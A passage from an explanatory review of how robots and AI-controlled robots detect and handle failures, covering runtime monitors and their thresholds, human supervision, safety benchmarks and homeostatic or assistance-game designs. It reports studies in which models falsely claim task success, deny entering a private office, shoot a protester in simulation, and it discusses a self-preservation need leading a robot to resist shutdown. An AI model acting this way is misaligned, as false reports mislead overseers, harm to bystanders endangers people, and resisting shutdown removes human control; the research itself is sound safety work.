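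Thierauf and Scheutz object that recovery routines are often fixed responses to failures developers anticipated. They want robots to work out the cause of a fault and plan around it. One of Sentry's dive reports describes people doing this for the robot. The crew had attached a methane sensor to the vehicle's recovery hook, and the sensor's uneven drag made Sentry hard to control above 0.6 m/s. Sentry completed the planned survey levels but wandered considerably off course. For the following surveys, the operators added a rule limiting its forward speed to 0.6 m/s.

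## Can an outside monitor catch a failure in time?

Sentry's operators could add a speed limit because they had noticed the vehicle wandering. A runtime monitor checks for such problems while a robot is working, by computing a score and raising an alarm when the score gets too high. The judges in FailBench had the whole video of an attempt, but a monitor has to detect a failure before the attempt ends.

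### What a monitor can read

A monitor can use the policy's internal activations, the movements the policy plans, or the scene around the robot.

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes on the way from its input to its output. SAFE, which Gu and colleagues published in 2025, looks for signs of trouble in them. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, describe the procedure:

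1. Developers run the policy many times, record its activations just before the final layer at every step, and label each attempt a success or a failure.
2. They train a small network to turn the activations at each step into a failure score.
3. They use further successful attempts to set an alarm threshold.
4. During a new attempt, the monitor computes the score at every step and raises an alarm when it crosses the threshold.

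This can reveal a hazard that the policy's network detects but that doesn't change its movements, as happened with the driving model that ran into obstacles. But the labels are crude. If the robot carries the mug well for 20 seconds and then drops it, all 20 seconds count as failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains its monitor to find the worst moment instead. Training pushes the highest score in a failed attempt above the highest score in a successful one. It also pushes the scores after the steepest rise in a failed attempt above the scores before it.

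Both methods need recorded failures. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, use only the demonstrations that trained the policy, and measure how far new activations are from the usual ones. For a single activation with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the distance is

((value − μ) / σ)²

If an activation averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 3.5 is three standard deviations above average and scores 3 squared, or 9. The full version, the squared Mahalanobis distance, combines all the activations and accounts for those that usually rise and fall together.

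VLA-FAIL also checks the planned movements. Suppose the policy plans ten steps, carries out five and then plans again. The last five steps of the old plan cover the same moments as the first five of the new one. If the old plan takes the mug to the left of a vase and the new one takes it to the right, something may be wrong. The monitor averages the differences between the two plans and divides by the hand's speed, because a 1 cm disagreement matters more in slow, precise work. It then smooths the result:

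new score = 0.9 × previous score + 0.1 × latest disagreement

One change of plan has little effect on the score, but repeated changes raise it. The alarm sounds if either the activations or the plans cross their threshold.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, which uses an earlier form of this check called STAC. STAC samples many plans at each moment, since a policy may have several good ways round a vase, and compares the sets from consecutive moments. A robot that has stalled can still have consistent plans, so Sentinel also asks a vision-language model whether the video shows progress. FIPER (Römer and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a policy's sampled plans differ at a single moment and how unfamiliar the observation is. It raises an alarm only if both scores are high.

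Monitors that use the scene can work with a policy whose activations are unavailable. Schneider, Welte and Rayyes (2026), in *RAFAIL*, check the relationships between pairs of things, such as the gripper and the mug:

1. Before deployment, a vision-language model looks at successful demonstrations, lists the relevant objects and ranks how much each relationship matters at different stages.
2. The developers train a separate detector for each relationship on the successful demonstrations.
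3. They also train the policy to estimate how far the task has progressed and which relationships matter now.
4. While the robot works, the program tracks the objects and compares the 3D shape of each pair with what is normal at that stage.
5. It raises an alarm if a relationship looks abnormal and also matters at that stage.

The last condition keeps the monitor from raising an alarm about the gap between the mug and the table while the robot is still reaching for the mug.

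### Setting the threshold

Developers often set the threshold by conformal prediction, which uses only successful attempts. Suppose a developer has 99 successful mug deliveries that played no part in training the monitor and will accept false alarms on 5% of successful deliveries. The developer notes the highest score in each delivery and sorts these 99 peaks from smallest to largest. The threshold is the peak in position

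(99 + 1) × (1 − 0.05) = 95

If the next successful delivery resembles the other 99, its peak is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 peaks. It exceeds the 95th smallest of the original peaks only if it ranks in the top five, which happens 5% of the time.

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 deliveries the developer might have collected. For any one set, the true rate could easily be 3% or 8%. With only 20 deliveries, the same rule sets the threshold at the highest recorded peak, so one odd delivery can raise it far above the other peaks. With fewer than 19, no recorded peak is high enough to guarantee 5%.

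SAFE lets the threshold vary during the attempt because even a good attempt can score higher at some stages. Seligmann and colleagues keep it constant because their attempts differ too much in length.

Park and colleagues state that the guarantee requires the new successful runs to be exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means that nothing relevant has changed between them. A new lamp in the kitchen could break this condition.

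The method doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch any failures, because the calculation used only successes. A monitor that produced random scores would also meet the 5% target, flagging 5% of the successes and 5% of the failures.

### How many failures monitors catch, and how early

Agia reports that the monitor Sentinel detected over 97% of the failures of diffusion policies, which generate movements by gradually removing noise from random ones. These kinds of failure were new to the monitor. Later tests on other policies gave lower and much more variable results.

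*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compares several monitors in simulation. Its own monitor uses one network to evaluate the current camera image and another to predict the risk after the planned movements, and either can raise the alarm. The table shows results for two policies on different sets of tasks, averaged over false-alarm targets from 5% to 25%. The time of the first alarm is the average share of a failed attempt that had passed when the alarm was raised, with missed failures counted as 100%.

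| Monitor | Balanced accuracy, π0 | First alarm, π0 | Balanced accuracy, Fast-WAM | First alarm, Fast-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 58% | 24% | 51% | 27% |
| FIPER | 87% | 52% | 60% | 59% |
| SAFE, simpler version | 87% | 38% | 56% | 72% |
| ReAP | 87% | 40% | 78% | 59% |

Three monitors were equally accurate on π0, but two of them were not much better than chance on Fast-WAM. The tasks changed along with the policy, so the table doesn't show which change caused the drop. STAC's early alarms are no advantage here, since a monitor that raised an alarm at the start of every attempt would score 0% for time and 50% for accuracy.

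Results on real robots were similarly uneven. Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL on six tasks with two policies, using 20 successful runs to set each threshold. It caught 33% to 100% of failures and wrongly flagged 0% to 33% of successes, although some of the false-alarm rates are based on only a handful of successful runs. They had set a target false-alarm rate of 5% for each of the two checks, so the combined monitor could be expected to flag up to 10% of successes. In a kitchen task, the activation check caught every failure of one policy but only 1% of the other's. The combined monitor still worked for the second policy because the plan check caught 89% of its failures.

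Schneider and colleagues ran their scene monitor on 178 attempts at three tasks. It caught 58.5% of the failures and flagged 11.6% of the successes. When it ignored whether a relationship mattered at that stage of the task, it caught 85.9% of the failures but flagged 69.8% of the successes. FIPER caught at most 10.4% of the failures on the same attempts. Schneider and colleagues had to adapt FIPER to a policy that does not summarise the scene in a single set of numbers, which may partly explain why its results differ from those in the table.

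How early an alarm has to come depends on the failure. A mug that slides off a table 75 cm high reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds. In Park and colleagues' test, a vision-language model that answered questions about the video took 2.3 seconds per check and had a balanced accuracy of 71%, while Hide-and-Seek took a thousandth of a second and reached 84%. In Liu and colleagues' test, the policy alone took 67 milliseconds to plan. STAC and FIPER each took about 224 milliseconds, including the policy's own computation, because both need many sampled plans.

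A fast monitor can still be late if it reacts only once something has visibly gone wrong. Schneider and colleagues marked the moment of each failure by hand, and their monitor's alarms tended to come close to that moment. That is soon enough to stop a robot from setting a mug down in the wrong place, but not to save a mug that has already fallen off the table. Agia uses a fast check on the plans to detect erratic movement, which could cause a collision. A slower vision-language model detects stalls, since a stalled robot does no immediate damage.

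Some failures don't affect the signals a monitor uses. Seligmann and colleagues warn that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instructions, such as one that smoothly carries Anna's coffee to Ben. Schneider and colleagues expect their monitor to miss small position errors and problems with contact forces that don't change the visible shape of the scene.

### When the scene changes

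Rajaprakash and colleagues tested SAFE under the kind of changes a household would make. They trained it and set its thresholds mainly on ordinary pick-and-place runs by a real arm. In the test runs, they introduced new objects and tasks, clutter, different lighting and different starting positions for the arm. Their measure was F1, which combines the share of alarms that are real (precision) with the share of failures caught (recall):

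F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With the π0 policy, SAFE scored 0.41, averaged over a wide range of thresholds. Labeling every attempt a failure would have scored 0.73, because about 58% of the attempts failed. At the setting meant to allow 10% false alarms, SAFE scored 0.17. At that failure rate, a score of 0.17 means SAFE probably caught only about 9% to 16% of the failures.

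SAFE did better with another policy, π0-FAST, scoring 0.75 against 0.77 for calling everything a failure. In simulation, it beat that rule with both policies tested.

The real-robot test doesn't show how much of the poor result came from the changes, because Rajaprakash and colleagues report no score for the same monitor in an unchanged scene. They also give no separate figures for lighting, objects and wording. Their improved version suggests that the mismatch mattered. When they added runs with distracting objects, altered backgrounds and reworded instructions to both the training data and the runs that set the threshold, the score with π0 rose from 0.41 to 0.54, still below 0.73. Adding the runs only to the training data worked slightly better, at 0.58. The data sets were small, with 17 ordinary successes for training and 14 for setting the threshold.

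More variety did not always help. In simulation, Rajaprakash and colleagues also tried changing the lighting and table surface, and giving instructions that used passive sentences or "do not". Training on all of these mostly gave worse results than using only distracting objects and simple rewording. They also reversed some goals, telling the robot to put a bowl anywhere except on the plate. The policy's success rate fell from over 90% to between 50% and 60%, and training the monitor on these attempts did not generally make it better at detecting failures.

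New tasks can have a similar effect. In Park and colleagues' tests on a real arm, SAFE's balanced accuracy fell from 99% on familiar tasks with cubes to 80% on unfamiliar ones, but in a toy kitchen it rose from 78% to 88%. Hide-and-Seek's accuracy stayed between 91% and 97% throughout. A developer can't predict from a good score on familiar tasks how well a monitor will do on new ones.

### Why most alarms can be false

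Suppose the mug robot makes 1,000 deliveries and 50 fail. Suppose its monitor catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 10% of the successes, which is better than most of the results above.

- It catches 45 of the 50 failures.
- It wrongly flags 95 of the 950 successes.
- It therefore raises 140 alarms, of which 45, or 32%, are real.

The false alarms outnumber the real ones because there are 19 times as many successes as failures. If the robot improves until only 5 deliveries in 1,000 fail, the same monitor raises about 104 alarms, of which four or five are real. To make half the alarms real at the original failure rate, the developer would have to cut the share of successes that trigger a false alarm from 10% to below 5%, without missing more failures.

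Published tests can hide this problem because they usually contain many failures. Of Schneider and colleagues' 178 attempts, 135 failed, partly because the researchers had moved objects and added clutter on purpose. Their monitor caught 79 of the failures and flagged 5 of the 43 successes, so 94% of its alarms were real. With the same detection and false-alarm rates in the kitchen, it would raise about 139 alarms in 1,000 deliveries, and 21% of them would be real.

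A second check can remove some false alarms. Schneider and colleagues describe an earlier system, by Rolland and colleagues, that marks the unusual part of an image and uses a vision-language model to check whether it is harmless. This slower model runs only when the fast detector has found something. But its delay matters if the mug is already tipping, and it can dismiss a real failure as harmless.

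### What happens after the alarm

Liu and colleagues write that a robot can respond to an alarm by stopping, planning again, switching to a fallback or asking a person for help. Detection tests rarely show whether any of these responses would have prevented the failure. In their own tests on real robots, Liu and colleagues recorded the alarms but did not let them change what the robot did.

Stopping is the simplest response and suits an arm that is about to hit something. But if a sudden stop would spill the coffee, the monitor can't make stopping safe. Developers have to design a safe way to stop for each stage of the task, like the spill-free braking routine or the F-16's backup controller.

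Trying again works if the failure was bad luck, such as a slightly misplaced grip, but not if the cause remains, so it helps to know what went wrong. Schneider and colleagues' monitor identifies the relationship that triggered the alarm. For correct alarms, this matched their own diagnosis 93% of the time in picking and placing, and 68% to 69% of the time in the other two tasks. The robot could try a new grasp after an alarm about the gripper and the mug, or move the mug to a better spot after one about the mug and the table.

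The threshold should also depend on the response to an alarm. If the robot only pauses for a second to look again, 95 false alarms add about a minute and a half over 1,000 deliveries. If a person spends five minutes on each one, they take nearly eight hours. A developer could therefore set a low threshold for a second look and a higher one for calling somebody.

Rajaprakash and colleagues suggest using human takeovers to improve both the policy and the monitor, though they haven't tested this.

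### The person who is supposed to be watching

Handing control to a person works only if that person is ready. Psychologists have known for decades that people are poor at watching machines that rarely fail. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that even a motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave people a flight simulation in which they did two tasks by hand while an automatic system managed the engines. People whose system had constant reliability noticed far fewer of its failures than people whose system varied in reliability. The problem did not appear when watching the engines was their only task. The Uber safety driver was in the situation these studies describe.

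An alarm is supposed to solve this by signaling when people need to look. Suppose one person supervises 20 kitchen robots that together make 1,000 deliveries in a ten-hour day. With the 90% monitor, an alarm sounds about every four minutes, and two out of three are false. The supervisor may start to dismiss alarms without checking them properly. A higher threshold makes alarms rarer and more often real, but the monitor then misses more failures, and a supervisor who relies on it is less likely to notice them.

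A person who takes over also needs time to understand the situation. If the robot hands over control while the mug is sliding, nobody can react in the remaining half second. The robot has to reach a stable position before handing over control, so it still needs an automatic fallback.

### Do two monitors cover for each other?

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of failures. If their misses are independent, both miss the same failure only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. But suppose half of each monitor's misses have a shared cause, such as a blocked camera. That cause alone makes both miss 5% of failures. Each monitor also misses another 5% separately, which is about 5.3% of the remaining 95%. The total is

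0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3%

The second monitor has cut the misses roughly in half, but the developer may have expected it to cut them by a factor of ten.

The results for VLA-FAIL show that this can happen with real monitors. In a task that required the robot to follow language instructions, the plan check missed 10% of one policy's failures and the activation check missed 11%. If the misses had been independent, the combined monitor would have missed about 1%, but it missed 8%. In a stacking task with the same policy, the checks missed 11% and 13% separately and 11% together. With the other policy on the stacking task, the misses were close to independent. The checks missed 65% and 47% separately and 34% together, compared with the 31% expected if the misses were independent. These figures are rough because each combination of task and policy had only about 80 runs.

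The rule for combining alarms also matters. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either check does, while FIPER raises one only if both do. The table applies these rules to the 1,000 deliveries, assuming two independent monitors that each catch 90% of failures and wrongly flag 10% of successes.

| Rule | Failures caught, out of 50 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 45 | 95 | 32% |
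| Alarm if either sounds | 49.5 | 180.5 | 22% |
| Alarm only if both sound | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |

Requiring both removes 90% of the false alarms but about doubles the number of missed failures. That trade-off may be acceptable when each alarm calls a busy supervisor. Acting on either one makes more sense when the response causes little disruption, such as slowing down.

Shared causes are easy to overlook because the monitors can look different. Schneider and colleagues' scene monitor doesn't use the policy's activations, but it relies on the policy's estimates of progress and of which relationships matter. If the policy wrongly estimates that the robot has delivered the mug, the monitor may ignore an abnormal grip. The monitor and the policy also depend on the same external camera. A weight sensor in the gripper would be a more independent check on whether the robot was still holding the mug,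 though it would not detect that the robot had given the mug to Ben.

Developers can measure how much the monitors' misses overlap by running all the monitors on the same failures and counting those that none of them caught. Multiplying their separate miss rates isn't a safe substitute, because it assumes the misses are independent. The test should also include the human supervisor under working conditions, since a supervisor who looks up only when an alarm sounds will miss every failure that all the monitors miss.

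## Can a robot come to share the concern itself?

Penalties, danger models, rules and monitors mostly cover failures that someone prepared them for. A person carrying the mug doesn't need that preparation. If Anna's guest mentions that milk makes them ill, the person doesn't add milk, even though nobody told them to treat it as a hazard. In a practical sense, a robot would share this concern if it responded to failures nobody had prepared it for roughly as the people around it would want.

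Researchers disagree about what a robot would need to share people's concern about failure. Many developers of general AI models think it mainly needs instructions, because their models have learned from human writing what people count as failure. Some philosophers and neuroscientists reply that a machine with nothing to lose can know what a failure is without caring about it. A third group, many of them computer scientists at UC Berkeley, would leave the robot uncertain about its objective and have it learn from people what they want.

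### Rules in ordinary language

A developer can give a general model the rule "don't hand hot drinks to small children" without choosing a penalty weight or defining "small" in terms of sensor readings. The model interprets the rule using what it has learned from text and images. But a written rule can't block an action the way a safety filter can, so the robot obeys only if the model applies the rule correctly.

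Google DeepMind used such rules in AutoRT, a system in which language models chose tasks for robots. OODA Loop describes AutoRT's "Robot Constitution", inspired by Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, as a set of prompts telling the model to avoid tasks involving people or animals. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) had models write and amend the rules. Automatic amendment raised one generated constitution's alignment rate on a new benchmark, ASIMOV, from 68.7% to 80.6%.

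Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, built a harder version, ASIMOV-2.0, with accident scenarios based on reports from US emergency departments. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the likely injury, judge its severity and predict how a proposed action would change the risk. Other questions use generated videos of accidents, or images in which the model has to respect a physical limit, such as a maximum load of 10 kg per arm.

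| What the model had to do | Result for models of September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Name the likely injury from a written scenario | 92.3% correct, averaged over the three leading models |
| Judge how an action would change the risk | 74% correct for the best model |
| Recognise the risk in a video | 27 points below text for Claude Opus 4.1, 40 below for GPT-5 |
| Point only to objects that respect a stated limit | Limit broken in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

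The models did best when they only had to know about danger, and worse when they had to see it or apply their knowledge to a particular body. Jindal and colleagues improved how well models applied that knowledge to a body by training them to reason through the stated limits before answering.

Google DeepMind has since released newer models and tests. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model follows safety instructions better than its predecessor. It can halt a humanoid robot when a person is near and let it resume once the area is clear. Google DeepMind cautions in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that its models' ability to detect people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A newer benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, is closer to the job of running a robot. It tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible and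 asks a human for help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). The latest benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, from November 2026, tests resistance to attempts to get around a robot's safeguards (EconoTimes, 2026, *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance*).

Recent models still show a gap between knowing what to do and doing it. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, gave five Claude models the same six everyday situations twice, once as written questions and once with control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always responded well in writing, but often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Haiku 5.5, one of the smaller models, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations,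 although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these figures don't estimate how often such failures would happen in a home.

Models also differ in how they treat people who aren't part of their task. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (2026), Kezin, hronir and Chua gave models control of a simulated armed robot and told them only to deliver a package. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance. Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Astra 6.2 never shot anyone. A developer who relies on a model's general knowledge therefore also relies on that model's priorities.

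### LEAF: failures the robot has to find for itself

A robot that shares our concern about failure also has to notice its own failures. In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in November 2026 with general models controlling a simulated robot arm. They distinguish slips from traps. A slip is a small error, such as a missed grasp, which the robot can usually fix by repeating the action. In a trap, the obvious approach fails every time because of something the robot can't easily see. For example, a key may turn in only one direction, or a card may be too thin to pick up until the robot slides it over the edge of the board.

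LEAF has 40 tasks with such traps and three versions of each. The model receives camera images and sends movement commands, but it isn't told whether it has succeeded until it declares the attempt finished or uses up its allowance. If it has failed, it can try again, up to three attempts in all. On most tasks, the program puts everything back before each new attempt.

| Model controlling the arm | Success on first attempt | Success within three attempts |
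|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 47.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.7% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.5% | 20.0% |

In 87% of its first-attempt successes, GPT-6 Astra made an error and repaired it before finishing. Its improvement over three attempts was not due to luck alone. On the tasks that reset, it reached 86% when it kept its record of earlier attempts, but only 62% when a fresh copy without that record made each retry.

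But the test program told the model that it had failed before the second and third attempts. A household robot would need a person, or one of the imperfect judges described earlier, to tell it this. The models often didn't recognise failures that were hard to see. One task is to put coloured cubes into two boxes, one of which has a nearly invisible lid. In that task and another with a deceptive container, the models claimed success in 85% of their failed attempts.

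For 69% of their false claims on these two tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had mentioned an anomaly in their written reasoning and explained it away. For example, when the gripper stopped early above the covered box, Opus 5.5 concluded that the cube had reached the bottom and released it. It later described the cubes as verified, although two of them lay on top of the lid. No model removed the lid in any of the 36 attempts at this task.

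Xie and colleagues gave fresh copies of the models different amounts of information about a failed attempt. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 43% of retries when told only that the attempt had failed, and on 93% when also told the hidden cause. Telling GPT-6 Astra the cause raised its success rate from 29% to 71%. The leading models could usually carry out a repair once they were told what was wrong, so their main difficulty was diagnosis.

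They were also poor at noticing when they had undone their own work. On the tasks where Xie and colleagues tracked this, a later movement spoiled a completed step in about a third of Opus 5.5's attempts and half of GPT-6 Astra's. Across the models, the robot restored everything it had lost in at most a third of those attempts. The mug robot could make the same mistake by delivering the coffee, knocking it over while setting down the sugar, and then going on to fetch a spoon.

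Instructions alone helped with some of this. Xie and colleagues told GPT-6.1 Sol to test its physical assumptions with small, reversible movements, to recheck completed steps, and to change at least one important choice after a failure. First-attempt success rose only from 47.5% to 52.5%, but success within three attempts rose from 75% to 90%. False claims of completion fell from 22% to 14%.

Diagnosis also limits models that write and revise a robot's program. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same kind of feedback from simulated trials. After two rounds of revision, Claude Opus 5's success rate rose from 45% to 74%, while GPT-6 Astra's rose from 43% to 48%.

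In one task, the robot had to hang up a wrench. A model that received feedback only on whole attempts succeeded 7% of the time. It kept changing the final reach, although the error came from an earlier estimate of where the wrench's ring was. Feedback on each meaningful step of the program raised the success rate to 90%.

### ICLWorld: giving up or declaring success

A robot can also recognise a failure without being able to fix it. In *ICLWorld*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six models rules for computer tasks and 50 tasks with a simulated two-armed robot. The rules were often arbitrary, such as loading four blocks into a box in a particular colour order. The models learned each rule from a text or a video of a person following it.

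Failures rarely came from misunderstanding the rule. In one part of the study, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 98% of multiple-choice questions about the robot rules before acting, but completed only about 20% of the corresponding tasks. In one run, it had the colour order right and started with the correct block, but the block didn't settle into place. The model tried several times to grasp it again, then stopped and reported that it couldn't correct the block's position.

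Liu and colleagues counted how the failed robot runs ended.

| Model | Gave up | Declared the task done | Reached the step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 56% | 0% |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra completed similar shares of the robot tasks, 27% and 26%, so their success rates don't explain why their failed runs ended differently. That difference matters to anyone who relies on the robot's report. In 100 runs at these rates, Opus 5.5 would succeed in 27 and wrongly declare success in about 41. If every success also ended with a declaration of success, about 40% of Opus 5.5's declarations would be true, compared with about 59% of GPT-6 Astra's.

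A model that gives up has usually recognised that the task is unfinished. But giving up is an imperfect measure of recognition, because a model that gives up more readily will make fewer false claims even if it judges the scene no better. GPT-6 Astra also made false claims in LEAF when the obstacle was a transparent lid, so its advantage in ICLWorld may be limited to failures that are easy to see.

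These counts don't show whether the robot would do anything useful about a failure it had recognised, because in ICLWorld the run ends when the robot gives up. A person who can't deliver a leaking mug would put it in the sink, tell Anna and wipe the floor. To test for that kind of concern, researchers would have to let the simulation continue after the robot gave up, and score whether the robot made the scene safe and accurately reported what had happened.

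### "Computers don't give a damn"

Even a robot that did all this would probably not have satisfied the philosopher John Haugeland. In *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), he wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". He was writing about stories, and argued that to follow one about shame or loss, a reader has to grasp why such things matter, which only a being that cares about its own life and who it is can do.

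Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, made a related argument about robots in *Robot Says: Whatever* (2018). Human goals come from needs, such as those for food, safety and other people's respect. An AI system may have goals, but people supplied them, and failing to reach them doesn't matter to the system. Boden thought that only living things have needs, so it makes no sense to attribute them to a machine.

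A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger might seem to be a counterexample, but it doesn't metabolize in the strongest sense. Boden's *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1999) discusses robots of this kind and distinguishes three senses of metabolism. In the weakest, a system merely depends on energy. In the second, it has its own store of energy and uses it to keep its body going. In the strongest, it uses energy to build and maintain its own body. A vacuum cleaner might satisfy the second sense, but it doesn't grow or repair its own parts.

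General models make Haugeland's argument harder to test than it was in 1979. They can generate explanations of why a broken mug upsets its owner, which looks like the kind of understanding he thought a machine with nothing at stake would lack. His defenders can reply that the models only reproduce what people have written. In the toddler example, the model brought the knife despite having information about the danger, which seems to support them. But Bhamidipaty and colleagues attribute many such failures to errors in how the model interprets its surroundings, and a caring person who mistook a knife for a spoon would also hand it over.

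The LEAF results also suggest that not every failure comes from a lack of caring. The models made far more successful repairs when they were told the hidden cause of a failure, even though this gave them no stake in the outcome. The results don't show whether the models cared, but better diagnosis was enough to fix much of the behaviour.

### Giving a machine something to lose

Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio accept that a robot can't care unless it has something at stake, but they think engineers could build robots that do. In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), they propose robots that have to regulate their own condition to keep working. This is modeled on homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps its temperature, energy and other internal conditions within a range it can survive. They suggest using soft materials with sensors throughout,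 so that the robot can be damaged and can detect the damage. They think such a robot could develop an equivalent of feelings, which would indicate whether things were going well or badly for it.

Researchers can already train agents to regulate themselves by reinforcement learning. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Integrating Reward Collection and Physiological Stability*, define a drive D, which measures how far the agent's internal state is from a set point. The reward is the reduction in that distance:

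reward = D before the action − D after it

Suppose a robot's battery should be at 80% and is at 60%, so D is 20. Charging it to 70% earns 10 points. Charging it from 80% to 90% loses 10, because the battery moves away from the set point. The robot also can't gain by draining its battery and recharging it. It loses 10 points first and gets 10 back later, when discounting makes them worth slightly less.

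This looks like the potential-based bonus described earlier, but it doesn't cancel out. If the robot runs indefinitely, the discounted rewards add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive at the start and γ is the discount factor. The first term is fixed, so the best policy keeps the later drives as small as possible. In other words, the reward makes staying near the set point a goal in itself.

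Experiments show that this can produce flexible behaviour. In *Emergence of Integrated Behaviors Through Direct Optimization for Homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2024) trained agents in two simulated environments. The agents learned to behave differently depending on their internal state, without a separate reward for each behaviour.

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need Is All You Need*, made a neural network vulnerable to its own mistakes. The network classified images of digits or clothing, and its classifications could change how fast its own artificial neurons learned, so a wrong one could damage its ability to learn. When the researchers kept changing which label went with which image, this network adapted better than an ordinary one, and its advantage was largest when the changes came fastest. Both studies support the claim that self-regulation can help a machine adapt,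 but neither tested whether the machine felt anything.

### From the robot's hand to Anna's mug

Compared with other robots, one that regulates its own condition may treat a person's mug worse. Suppose its soft hand should stay at 25 °C, and spilt coffee heats it to 45 °C. D stays near 20 if the robot carries the mug for another five steps, but the hand starts to cool at once if the robot lets go. Dropping the mug is therefore the best action under the homeostatic reward alone.

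If Anna recharged the robot only after a successful delivery, it would have a reason to protect the coffee, but only as a way to get electricity. That reason would disappear if the robot learned to plug itself in.

Yoshida and Man tested a more direct connection in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024). They trained pairs of simulated agents, each of which had to maintain its own condition. In one version, an agent could observe its partner's internal state. In another, the partner's distress also worsened the agent's own state. Agents learned to help only in the second version. Having to maintain their own condition was not enough to make these agents help, even when they could observe that a partner was in trouble.

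Coupling the robot's state to Anna's would bring back several of the problems with ordinary rewards. The robot can't measure her distress directly, so a learned model would have to estimate it from her face or voice. If that estimate rises only when she sees a broken mug, hiding the pieces would keep it as low as not breaking the mug. The designer also has to decide how strongly her distress affects the robot compared with its own hot hand, which is the same problem as choosing a penalty weight.

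This supports the objection that a designer still chooses what the machine needs, by setting the battery's target at 80% and deciding whether Anna's distress counts. A defender can reply that people didn't choose their needs either. Evolution gave them hunger and pain, and they still care about food and injury. On this view, a need belongs to whoever suffers when it isn't met, regardless of where it came from.

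That reply works better for a machine that can suffer lasting harm than for one whose owner can replace its battery and restart it unchanged, which is partly why Man and Damasio want robots to have vulnerable bodies. But even if the reply succeeds, the robot's own need may be the wrong one for a kitchen. A strong need to keep running could also give the robot a reason to resist being switched off.

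### A robot that is unsure of its objective

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced assistance games, which start from the person's goals instead of the robot's needs. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The robot starts with a range of possibilities and narrows them by watching the person. If it sees Anna making coffee every morning, it should learn to get coffee for her, not to want coffee for itself.

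Suppose the mug robot finds a half-full mug of cold coffee on Anna's desk. Clearing it away is worth 5 points if she has finished and −10 if she hasn't. Asking her costs half a point for the interruption, and leaving the mug alone scores 0. If the robot estimates a 60% chance that she has finished, its average scores are

- clear it away: 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1
- leave it: 0
- ask, and clear it only if she agrees: 0.6 × 5 − 0.5 = 2.5

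Asking is best whenever the robot's estimate is between 10% and 95%. The robot asks because Anna's answer gives it information about its own score, so nobody had to write a rule about cold coffee or tell it to ask. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues used the same reasoning to show that an uncertain robot can have an incentive to let a person switch it off. If the person decides rationally, their decision to stop the robot is evidence that continuing would have been a mistake.

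Inverse reward design applies this uncertainty to a reward that somebody has already written. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, have the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. The robot compares possible true rewards using Bayes' rule:

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

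The first factor on the right is high if the written reward would have led to behaviour in the training environment that scores well under that possible true reward.

Suppose the designer trained the mug robot in a house with bare floors, and its reward has no term for carpets. In a new house, the shortest route crosses a white carpet and saves 3 points. A robot that takes the reward literally crosses the carpet. A robot using inverse reward design reasons that the training house had no carpet, so the designer would have written the same reward whether crossing one was worth −20, 0 or +20. The written reward is therefore no evidence that carpets are harmless.

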